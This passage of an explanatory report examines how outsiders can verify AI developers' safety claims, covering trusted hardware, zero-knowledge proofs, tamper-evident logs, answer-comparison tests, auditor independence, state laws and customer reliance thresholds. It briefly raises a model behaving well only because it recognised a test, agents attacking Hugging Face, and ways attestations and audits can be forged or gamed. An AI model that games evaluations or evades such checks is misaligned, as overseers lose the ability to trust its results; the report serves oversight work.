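Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The trusted execution environment (TEE) worked only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU.

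The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its table implies about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). The lower figure seems to leave out the cost of the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support TEEs to bring the total down to about five times.

Fitting the model into the TEE also required compressing it, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The TEE can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they behave alike. In a test of dangerous abilities, a compressed model could therefore stay below a threshold that the full model exceeds.

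GPUs with TEEs are now available, and checking the hardware takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds to check an Intel processor with an Nvidia H200 GPU.

### Google's pilot

In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Such a test hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. OpenMined, whose software the pilot used, makes the same claim in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

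Calling the model "frontier-class" is generous, because it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025 that ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested it with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret prompts. The work was still a large advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the obsolete model GPT-2 was tested on five rows of data.

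Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, acknowledge the gaps. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Outsiders can't reproduce some of the other software exactly. Google's own services also signed and checked the hardware report.

Normally, a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat a TEE. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so AVERI had to trust Google in several places to keep its prompts secret from Google. AVERI knew this and accepted it. A test on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

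Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they cite Nvidia, which sells the chips. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Model size will be another obstacle, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s, and the pilot used one. The paper also gives no score for Gemini, so customers can learn that the method works but not whether the model is safe.

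### Whether to trust the chip

Anyone who can make a chip sign a false report can fake evidence of a test that never happened. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that a person with physical access to a server can forge such reports on Intel's TDX, the technology that protected the main processor's memory in Google's pilot. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device needed costs under $200 and there is no simple software fix. The attack also affects AMD's chips. Both companies replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside the threats they design against.

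That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, but much less reassuring if the bank distrusts the developer and the developer owns the building where the test runs.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw in AMD processors, disclosed in April 2026, that let a dishonest cloud operator forge reports using only software, without physical access. AMD has issued updates, and a verifier can reject reports from machines without them, but a report signed before anyone knew about the flaw remains doubtful.

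Signed reports also identify the software but not the machine it runs on. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that an attacker could exploit this to redirect a customer's data to a compromised machine, even after the customer has verified a legitimate one.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from several manufacturers, so a relying party can choose which signature to trust. A forger would then have to compromise every chip to fool everyone. But each extra chip is another place the weights or the test could leak from.

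### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on a chip maker's honesty. For AI, the statement is usually that the model behind a published commitment produced a particular output from a particular input. The developer turns the model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations, then computes a short proof that it knows weights satisfying them all. If the cryptography is sound, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

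*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining zero-knowledge proofs into a certificate showing that a private model had reached a stated score on a public test. An outsider could check the certificate without repeating the test.

Making the proofs is very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. If each of the 1,000 runs in Astra's scope test needed 100 proofs, one machine working at that speed would need about 15 months to make them all, and Astra is surely much larger than Llama-2-7B.

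The same paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds. The developer reveals the model's calculations along one path through the network, which exposes the few weights involved. The proof is also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. It depends on a statistical assumption about how much different models' internal values differ, which is weaker support than cryptography.

Readers should check what researchers measured and what they estimated. *NanoZK* (2026) divides a model into layers and produces proofs of under 4 kilobytes for each part of a layer. But it measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and projected the time for GPT-2, whose smallest version has a width of 768. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training and gives figures for models of up to 13 billion parameters. It calculated them by timing individual operations on artificial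 data and adding up the results, without training a whole model under proof.

A valid cryptographic proof can still certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the test data in advance can tailor a model to it. One such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but it proved only how the model had performed on the audit data.

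Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable, three more would be if auditors used public data as the schemes' designers suggested, and three were resistant. The remedy is to test with fresh data that neither the model nor its training could have depended on. OpenAI should therefore publish Astra's hash before it learns anything about the test, and a verifier shouldn't reuse a test the developer has seen.

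### Tamper-evident logs

A log can cover everything a developer chooses to record, while the earlier methods concern particular models and outputs. In a simple tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If OpenAI had published the latest hash on 11 August, a verifier could detect that someone removed 40 earlier runs the next day. A common variant, the Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. This lets the developer prove that a particular record was in the log without revealing the others.

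A log can also make slow proofs practical. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer publishes its model's hash and sends a commitment to its internal calculations with every answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer. After some answers, it reveals itself and demands proof that the right model produced them. As with samples of records, 59 random demands would give a 95% chance of catching a developer that cheated on 5% of answers. At zkLLM's speed, those proofs would take a little over six hours.

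*IMMACULATE* treats the storage needed, about 1 kilobyte per token, as negligible. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would create a petabyte of records daily, but it could delete them quickly because auditors make their demands immediately.

Researchers have proposed similar checks for training. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer post commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and picks which parts of the training to check only after the developer has finished. The check works only if most of the committee running it is honest and the developer keeps the underlying evidence. It also doesn't protect the privacy of data exposed in a dispute. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) records hashes while a developer adapts a model, so that a TEE can later check the work in blocks. It found that running all the training inside a TEE was impractical even for small models.

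No log can show that a developer recorded everything or that an entry was true when written. When Anthropic's faulty setting switched off logging for its contractors, a tamper-evident log of the remaining records would have passed every check.

### Recognising the audited model by its answers

A customer who can't check a hash can instead compare the deployed model's answers with those of the audited model. Over many questions, a model's answers form a recognisable statistical pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a standard two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

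*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer per question from the deployed model with several from a trusted copy. It scores the answers and ranks the deployed model's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many questions. The researchers used this test to look for a compressed version of Google's Gemma-2-9b, and also tried it on five models that companies offered to customers.

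A dishonest company can make it hard to detect that it is substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company could recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model, or use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it substitutes the cheaper model for 1% of requests, an auditor who sends 100 questions has a 37% chance of never reaching it. Even when an answer comes from the cheaper model, it may look ordinary.

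False alarms are a problem too. If a weekly test wrongly flags an honest company 5% of the time, the company has a 93% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 5%, but the test will then miss more small substitutions.

An honest company may also run the right model with settings that differ from the auditor's. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether any legitimate set-up of the claimed model could have produced the answers. Someone must decide which set-ups are legitimate. For a safety claim, a compressed model probably shouldn't count as one unless the verifier tested it, given how much Llama's score fell.

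*API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, so most customers could use it only for open-weight models. For a closed model like Astra, a verifier could save a large set of the model's answers during the audit and compare later answers with them. The verifier would have to keep the questions secret and ask them in a way that doesn't look like a test.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A signature on a test result can be valid even if the test is useless. If the verifier's scenarios are too easy, the banks will have solid evidence only that Astra passed an easy test. While the scenarios are secret, the banks can't judge how hard they are or check the answer key for mistakes. The verifier could let a second expert read the test, then publish it once it is no longer in use. The hash would show that the published test was the one the verifier had used. A signature also can't show whether Astra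 behaved well only because it recognised the test.

A hash also covers only one model. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage warns that a company could deceptively choose which model to show auditors, or that someone could build a secret data centre with smuggled chips. He suggests paying people who report either. The warning is realistic, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model. Proofs of training might eventually help show what a company's computers have been doing, but only for computers that outsiders know about.

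### What customers can use now

Companies already offer some of these protections. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The service's public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. Anthropic has published a technical approach to keeping prompts private. These descriptions come from the companies. A customer who knows that an approved version is running still doesn't know whether Microsoft should have approved it.

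| Method | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test inside a TEE | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one GPU | Pilot; related commercial services exist |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | zkLLM on Llama-2-7B; 388 seconds per proof | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 13 billion parameters, estimated from separate operations | Research |
| Tamper-evident log | Websites' security certificates | Established technique; uses for AI training are research |
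| Statistical comparison of answers | Rank-based test on five commercially hosted models | Usable for open-weight models, or with saved answers from an audit |

A bank could reasonably ask a developer today to publish a hash of each model release and of its test records. This costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware. The hashes would prove little on the day of release, but if a dispute arose a year later, an investigator could use them to detect whether the developer had replaced the model or changed the records.

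## Choosing a verifier who is independent of the developer

A published hash can prove that a developer didn't swap models, but someone still has to write the tests and judge the results, and the developer usually chooses who does. Brundage and colleagues report that developers share non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when a review happens, what it covers and whether anyone gets to read it.

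### How a developer can bend a review

A developer can get a flattering review from an honest reviewer by choosing which one to hire. Suppose competent reviewers disagree in good faith, and each has a 20% chance of clearing a model with a serious flaw. If the developer sounds out five of them and hires the most favourable, it has a 67% chance of finding one who will clear the model (1 − 0.8^5, if their opinions are independent). Customers see only the hired reviewer's opinion.

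A reviewer that earns much of its income from one developer is less independent because it can't easily afford to lose that client. The conflict is worse if the reviewer also sells the developer advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm that helped design a developer's controls may not assess them objectively. Her company sells AI assurance, so stricter rules might bring it business. Even a non-profit that takes no fee may need the developer's goodwill, because it can't do its work without access to the developer's models.

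The developer can also limit the review to its public models, or hand over a model three days before launch, too late for a test that takes weeks. It can control what the reviewer publishes, too. OpenAI had the right to block parts of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Although OpenAI didn't use that right, it could have influenced the wording, since a reviewer who expects an objection may write more cautiously.

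### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, in western India, by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

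- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward or punish them.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

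Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them. This suggests the false reports weren't just the work of a few dishonest firms. A customer of an AI company should therefore hesitate to accept a verifier's reputation in place of sound terms of engagement.

Pollution fell too, by about 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties because the regulator reserved them for extreme violations.

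The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the cheapest one, random assignment, might achieve much less without back-checks.

### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities in biology. Their staff often know one another and people at the developers. Random assignment among three verifiers wouldn't add much independence if all three wanted to please the same developer, and it could assign security experts to judge a biological risk. A public body could instead assemble a team with the right skills for each review.

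Back-checks would also be harder for AI, because they suit test results much better than judgements. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team could repeat OpenAI's scope test on Astra in much the same way, but no instrument can measure whether a "low" risk rating is right. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, point out that assessors of general-purpose models have great discretion over how they test, which leaves more room for bias.

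A more serious difference is that the regulator who received the audit reports in Gujarat could shut a plant down, which is partly why truthful auditing reduced pollution. If no law enforces a safety attestation, an honest audit might give customers more information about a model without making the developer change it.

The finding about incentives still seems likely to apply to AI evaluators. They may care more about safety than Gujarat's auditors cared about clean air, and many would badly damage their reputations by approving a dangerous model. But an auditor with discretion can be lenient in ways that are harder to catch than a false pollution reading.

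### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing pays and supervises the ones who work there, although they are supposed to serve the FAA in this role. The FAA has limited staff, and the arrangement gives it access to people who know the aircraft well.

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. When that sensor failed, pilots struggled to regain control. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

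A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the FAA came to approve the design. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA depended on Boeing's own employees to report information that could delay the company's most important product.

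Delegation wasn't the only cause. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a regulator that did all its own engineering might also have been deceived. American aviation also had an excellent safety record during decades of delegation. In 2020, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over who the representatives are and penalised managers who interfere with them.

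Each signatory of the White House Accord promised to form an internal team. That team would be in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives because it would face similar pressure from its employer but, under the Accord, have no regulator to report to.

### The certifier who always called ahead

Separate ownership doesn't guarantee a good check either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while its official documents described an approved medical gel. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

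Under EU law, the implants needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a member state. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which mainly assessed PIP's design file and quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. Before the inspectors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. Invoices might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

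The fraud came to light in 2010, after surgeons reported that implants were rupturing and French inspectors examined the factory. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland said that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. The EU's Court of Justice gave this some support in 2017, when it ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. But a certifier that looks only at what a company shows it may never see such evidence. The EU has since required surprise visits at least once every five years, and in 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

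An AI verifier could repeat the mistake of the company that certified PIP breast implants if it reads the developer's safety framework, interviews staff the developer suggests and tests the model copy the developer supplies. The women with PIP implants could at least sue the certifier. Auditors' contracts often exclude responsibility to readers, so a hospital that relies on an AI audit should find out whether the auditor accepts any.

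### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

The Accord allows this arrangement, and Illinois will soon require it. It is quick to set up, and developers may share secrets more readily with a firm they know. Listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so being paid by the developer doesn't in itself disqualify a verifier.

Brundage and colleagues would let developers pay their auditors only if safeguards are in place. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for easier ones. People should have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

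OpenAI also favours this arrangement, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under the policy plan OpenAI published in June 2026, developers would hire their own auditors, and the government would specify how audits are conducted but not the safety result a model must achieve. A developer could then pass a properly conducted audit without anyone having decided what level of safety is sufficient.

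### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or approves to certify AI developers or systems. In the usual proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and several IVOs compete to check whether developers achieve them.

The idea has two main sources. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) advocates "regulatory markets", in which private companies invest in inventing better ways to regulate AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that accepted private oversight would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Under Ball's proposal, the government would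 authorise several oversight bodies so that they could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

Supporters of IVOs argue that AI changes faster than governments can write rules, that most agencies can't afford technical experts, and that a private body can revise its tests as soon as a new danger appears. Fathom, a non-profit that backs IVO legislation, adds that IVOs should examine the models themselves, which it compares to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting the manufacturer's paperwork. TÜV Rheinland's failure is a good argument for examining the models directly.

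*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, objects to developers selecting and paying the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them, as they typically would under the leading proposals. More competition among IVOs could make their certificates worse. Competition usually improves a product because customers leave if it is bad, but an IVO's customer is the developer, which may want a quick and painless certificate, while the public wants a demanding one.

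Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that is too lenient. That helps only if somebody notices the leniency, and a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years, while the IVO collects a lot of fees. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and Fathom itself accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary certification more naturally than mandatory checks for catastrophic risks.

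The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would have a financial reason to check carefully, because it would have to pay for the damage if it approved a dangerous model. This is an advantage over an IVO, which keeps its fee whatever happens later. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to cover, and a catastrophe could bankrupt it. Insurers may also be unwilling to sell this insurance. Brundage and colleagues mention that some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

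### Assignment by a public body

A government agency could keep a list of qualified verifiers, assign one to each developer, and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat. According to Fathom, Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

Developers would reasonably worry about letting in an unfamiliar verifier who might also work for a competitor. The agency could let each developer object once, for a stated reason such as a security risk. It would also need protection from politicians who wanted to punish a particular developer.

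The shortage of verifiers is a practical obstacle. Soder and Oueslati suggested an EU rule that would help. Outside assessment would be the default, and a developer could skip it only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Evaluators would know there was demand for their work, although a developer might not search very hard.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer over a long period. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same. Six METR employees received access at Anthropic the following month, an early example of what such an arrangement might look like.

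An embedded evaluator can see internal models, notice when a safeguard changes and talk informally with staff. The developer can't easily prepare for an evaluator who is always there. PIP hid evidence before inspections, which would have been much harder with an inspector permanently on site.

An evaluator embedded at a developer may come to see problems as the developer's staff do, and may hope for a job there. Having plenty of access didn't make Boeing's representatives independent. An outside organisation should therefore employ and pay embedded evaluators, move them between companies every year or two, and keep the final say over what they publish. The pledges are also voluntary, so each developer can choose its evaluators and remove them. A relying party should treat a sudden end to an arrangement as a warning, especially if the developer doesn't explain it.

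### An auditor of auditors

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed a law in 2002 that restricted the consulting work auditors can sell to their audit clients. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards, inspects a sample of their audits and can fine or ban them.

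Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit board for AI auditors. The government would have the final say on its standards, and the board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They would probably benefit from more demand for audits, but they would also be among the first people the board inspected.

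An oversight board makes a lenient audit riskier for the auditor, much as Gujarat's back-checks did, but the conflict of interest remains because audited companies still pay their auditors. Such checks still seem necessary in accounting. The accounting board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An AI board would also have to develop its standards while the models kept changing.

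| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer hires a lenient firm or narrows the scope |
| IVO | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | IVOs win business by being lenient |
| Assigned auditor | A public body | A common fund | Too few qualified auditors, or political interference |
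| Embedded evaluator | So far, the developer | Depends on the agreement | Evaluators lose their distance, or the developer ends their access |
| Oversight board | Doesn't change who picks | Doesn't change who pays for audits | The board inspects too rarely or sets weak standards |

For catastrophic risks, assigned auditors under an oversight board seem best, with embedded evaluators to watch for changes between audits. Today, customers have to rely on auditors and evaluators the developer has chosen, so the terms of their engagement matter a great deal.

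### What the new state laws require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

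Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must describe its methods, list the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

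Publication is a big improvement on the Accord, but the developer may redact trade secrets and material that affects security. The audit also covers compliance with the statute, which mostly means checking that the developer has a safety framework and follows it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither makes a developer hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs) and how they could lose that status. The grounds for suspension that the agency is to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every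 year on its methods and on changes in its funding that could affect its independence.

An earlier version would have given developers much more protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified developer's model injured someone, there would have been a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person would have had to rebut that presumption even though the developer might have chosen the body that certified it. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to the injured person but gives developers less reason to volunteer.

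The other California law, AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This rule probably would not cover an audit that a company commissions only because of the Accord.

Registered auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They can't assign someone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors going to work for a company they audited is weak. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but may do so the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait a year. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead.

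The auditor must list the limits of the audit, including evidence it couldn't get. That list would be very useful to a customer, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Institute for Law and AI reports that a certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

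| Law | Must developers have an audit? | Who receives the audit report? | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if they are large | The public and the state, with redactions | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Not specified for individual audits | Agency criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but it restricts who may do certain audits | The audited company | 1 January 2029 |
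| Connecticut pilot | No | Depends on the pilot's rules | Authorised in May 2026 |

None of these laws stops a developer from approaching several auditors and hiring the most lenient. An Illinois developer could privately reject four auditors, and the public would see only the fifth auditor's report.

### A checklist for judging a verifier

A relying party can ask the developer and the verifier these questions. Most can be answered without revealing how a model works, so a refusal is also informative.

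| Subject | Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who chose the verifier, and whom else did the developer approach? | The developer chose after several private conversations |
| Independence | What share of the verifier's income, computing power or other support comes from this developer? | A large share, or no answer |
| Independence | Did the verifier help design what it checked? | Yes |
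| Independence | Which reviewers recently worked for the developer, and may they go there next? | No waiting period in either direction |
| Independence | Can the developer end the work early without explaining why? | Yes |
| Competence | Who did the work, and have they found serious problems in similar systems before? | Anonymous staff, or a record of nothing but passes |
| Competence | Did the team have the expertise for this particular risk? | General auditors judged a biological danger |
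| Competence | Does anyone inspect or repeat the verifier's work? | Nobody does |
| Freedom to publish | Who had the last word on the text? | The developer |
| Freedom to publish | Did both sides agree on publication before the results were known? | The developer decided afterwards |
| Freedom to publish | May the verifier say what it couldn't see and what the developer removed? | No |

METR's evaluation of Sol would do well on competence, because readers can judge METR by its earlier work. It would do less well on freedom to publish, because of OpenAI's veto.

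The Accord does not cover any of the three subjects, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, as Desai points out. Customers will have the most influence over the terms if they send these questions before the developers hire their auditors.

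## Setting limits on reliance and withdrawing it

Even an excellent verifier's report can go out of date while a customer still relies on it. It is best to decide what would end reliance before it begins, because a hospital that has trained 2,000 nurses to use a model will find reasons to keep it. The first person to read a bad report may also be the manager who bought the model.

### Writing the limits down first

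Suppose a bank relies on the rewritten claim that GPT-6 Astra would act outside its written authorisation in fewer than 1% of runs. Before it connects Astra to anything, the bank should record an expiry date, the assumptions behind its decision, and the events that would make it reconsider.

Brundage and colleagues recommend different audit timetables for different subjects. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and carry out a new review after a major change, such as a release or a serious incident. A bank can do something similar on a small scale.

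| Event | Why it matters | How the bank finds out | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expiry date passes | Small changes may have added up | Its own calendar | Ask for a current statement and a new check |
| New model version | The verifier tested a different model | The developer's notice, or a comparison of answers | Stay on the old version until someone tests the new one |
| Changed safeguard or tool | The same model may behave differently | The developer's notice, or the bank's own regular tests | Recheck the uses that the change affects |
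| Serious incident | The developer's tests may have missed something | The developer's notice, or the press | Ask whether the same cause could affect the bank |
| Refused access | The verifier can no longer confirm the claim | The verifier | Suspend reliance on claims that needed that access |
| Late disclosure | News of the other events may also arrive late | Comparing the dates of discovery and notice | Bring the expiry date forward and monitor more closely |

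The bank can also make one of its own assumptions false. If it relied on the claim because Astra had no access to payments, and an employee later connects Astra to the payment system, the bank should reconsider relying on it, even though OpenAI has changed nothing.

### How confident a relying party should be

Let *B* be the benefit of relying on a true claim and *L* the loss from relying on a false one. If the relying party thinks the claim is true with probability *q*, its expected gain from relying is

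*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *L*.

This is positive only if

*q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If a hospital would gain $1 million from a model whose safeguard works and lose $9 million from one whose safeguard doesn't, it should be more than 90% confident that the safeguard works before it relies on the developer's claim.

After the safeguard passed a fair test, the hospital in the earlier example was about 90.5% confident in it, and relying on it would gain the hospital about $50,000 on average. After a pass that the developer might have selected from several attempts, the hospital was only 81% confident, and relying on the safeguard would lose it $900,000 on average. The same published result could therefore justify either relying on the safeguard or not, depending on whether the developer disclosed every attempt.

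The first case is too close to call, because nobody can estimate confidence in a safeguard to within half a percentage point. The hospital would do better to look for a cheap way to reduce the loss, such as having a doctor check the model's output. If the possible loss were $10 million, the threshold would rise to 90.9% and the hospital should refuse. The hospital's figure for *L* should include harm to patients.

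The threshold can also help set an expiry date. Suppose the hospital starts out 95% confident, and each month there is a 1% chance that some unannounced change makes a true claim false. Its confidence after *n* months is 0.95 × 0.99^*n*, which stays above the 90% threshold for five months but not six. If it started at 90.5%, its confidence would fall below the threshold within the first month.

Leaving costs money as well. If it would cost *S* to switch to another product, a customer who thinks only about the coming year will stay as long as

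*q* > (*L* − *S*) / (*B* + *L*).

With a switching cost of $2 million, this threshold is only 70%. A hospital that is 81% confident would be wrong to start using the model but would lose less this year by keeping it than by leaving. Over three years, staying would cost $2.7 million on average, so a manager who looks only at this year's budget may make the wrong choice. The hospital can reduce the switching cost in advance by keeping a second supplier and making sure staff can still work without the model.

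### Withdrawing by degrees

A customer with doubts can limit its reliance on a developer's attestations without cancelling the contract. The steps below become more severe as confidence falls or the possible harm grows. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Step | When to take it | Who decides | Developer's chance to answer | What restores reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Something looks odd | Staff who manage the product | Five working days | A specific answer with records |
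| Recheck | The answer is incomplete, or the product has changed | The same staff, with a verifier | It can correct factual errors | A pass on a test that false claims often fail |
| Restrict | Confidence is too low for the riskiest uses | A risk officer outside the project | Before the decision, if waiting is safe | A new test of the restricted uses |
| Suspend | Confidence is too low for any use, or serious harm could happen soon | The risk officer, within hours | Within days afterwards | A known cause, a repair and an outside test |
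| End | The developer lied, broke its word repeatedly or never explained | The board or chief executive | A written reply before the final decision | A new claim, with no credit for past trust |

Restricting how a product is used can turn a bad bet into a reasonable one. At 81% confidence, the hospital could use the model only to draft letters that a doctor reads before sending. If this halves the benefit to $500,000 and cuts the possible loss to $1.5 million, the threshold falls to 75% and the hospital gains $120,000 on average.

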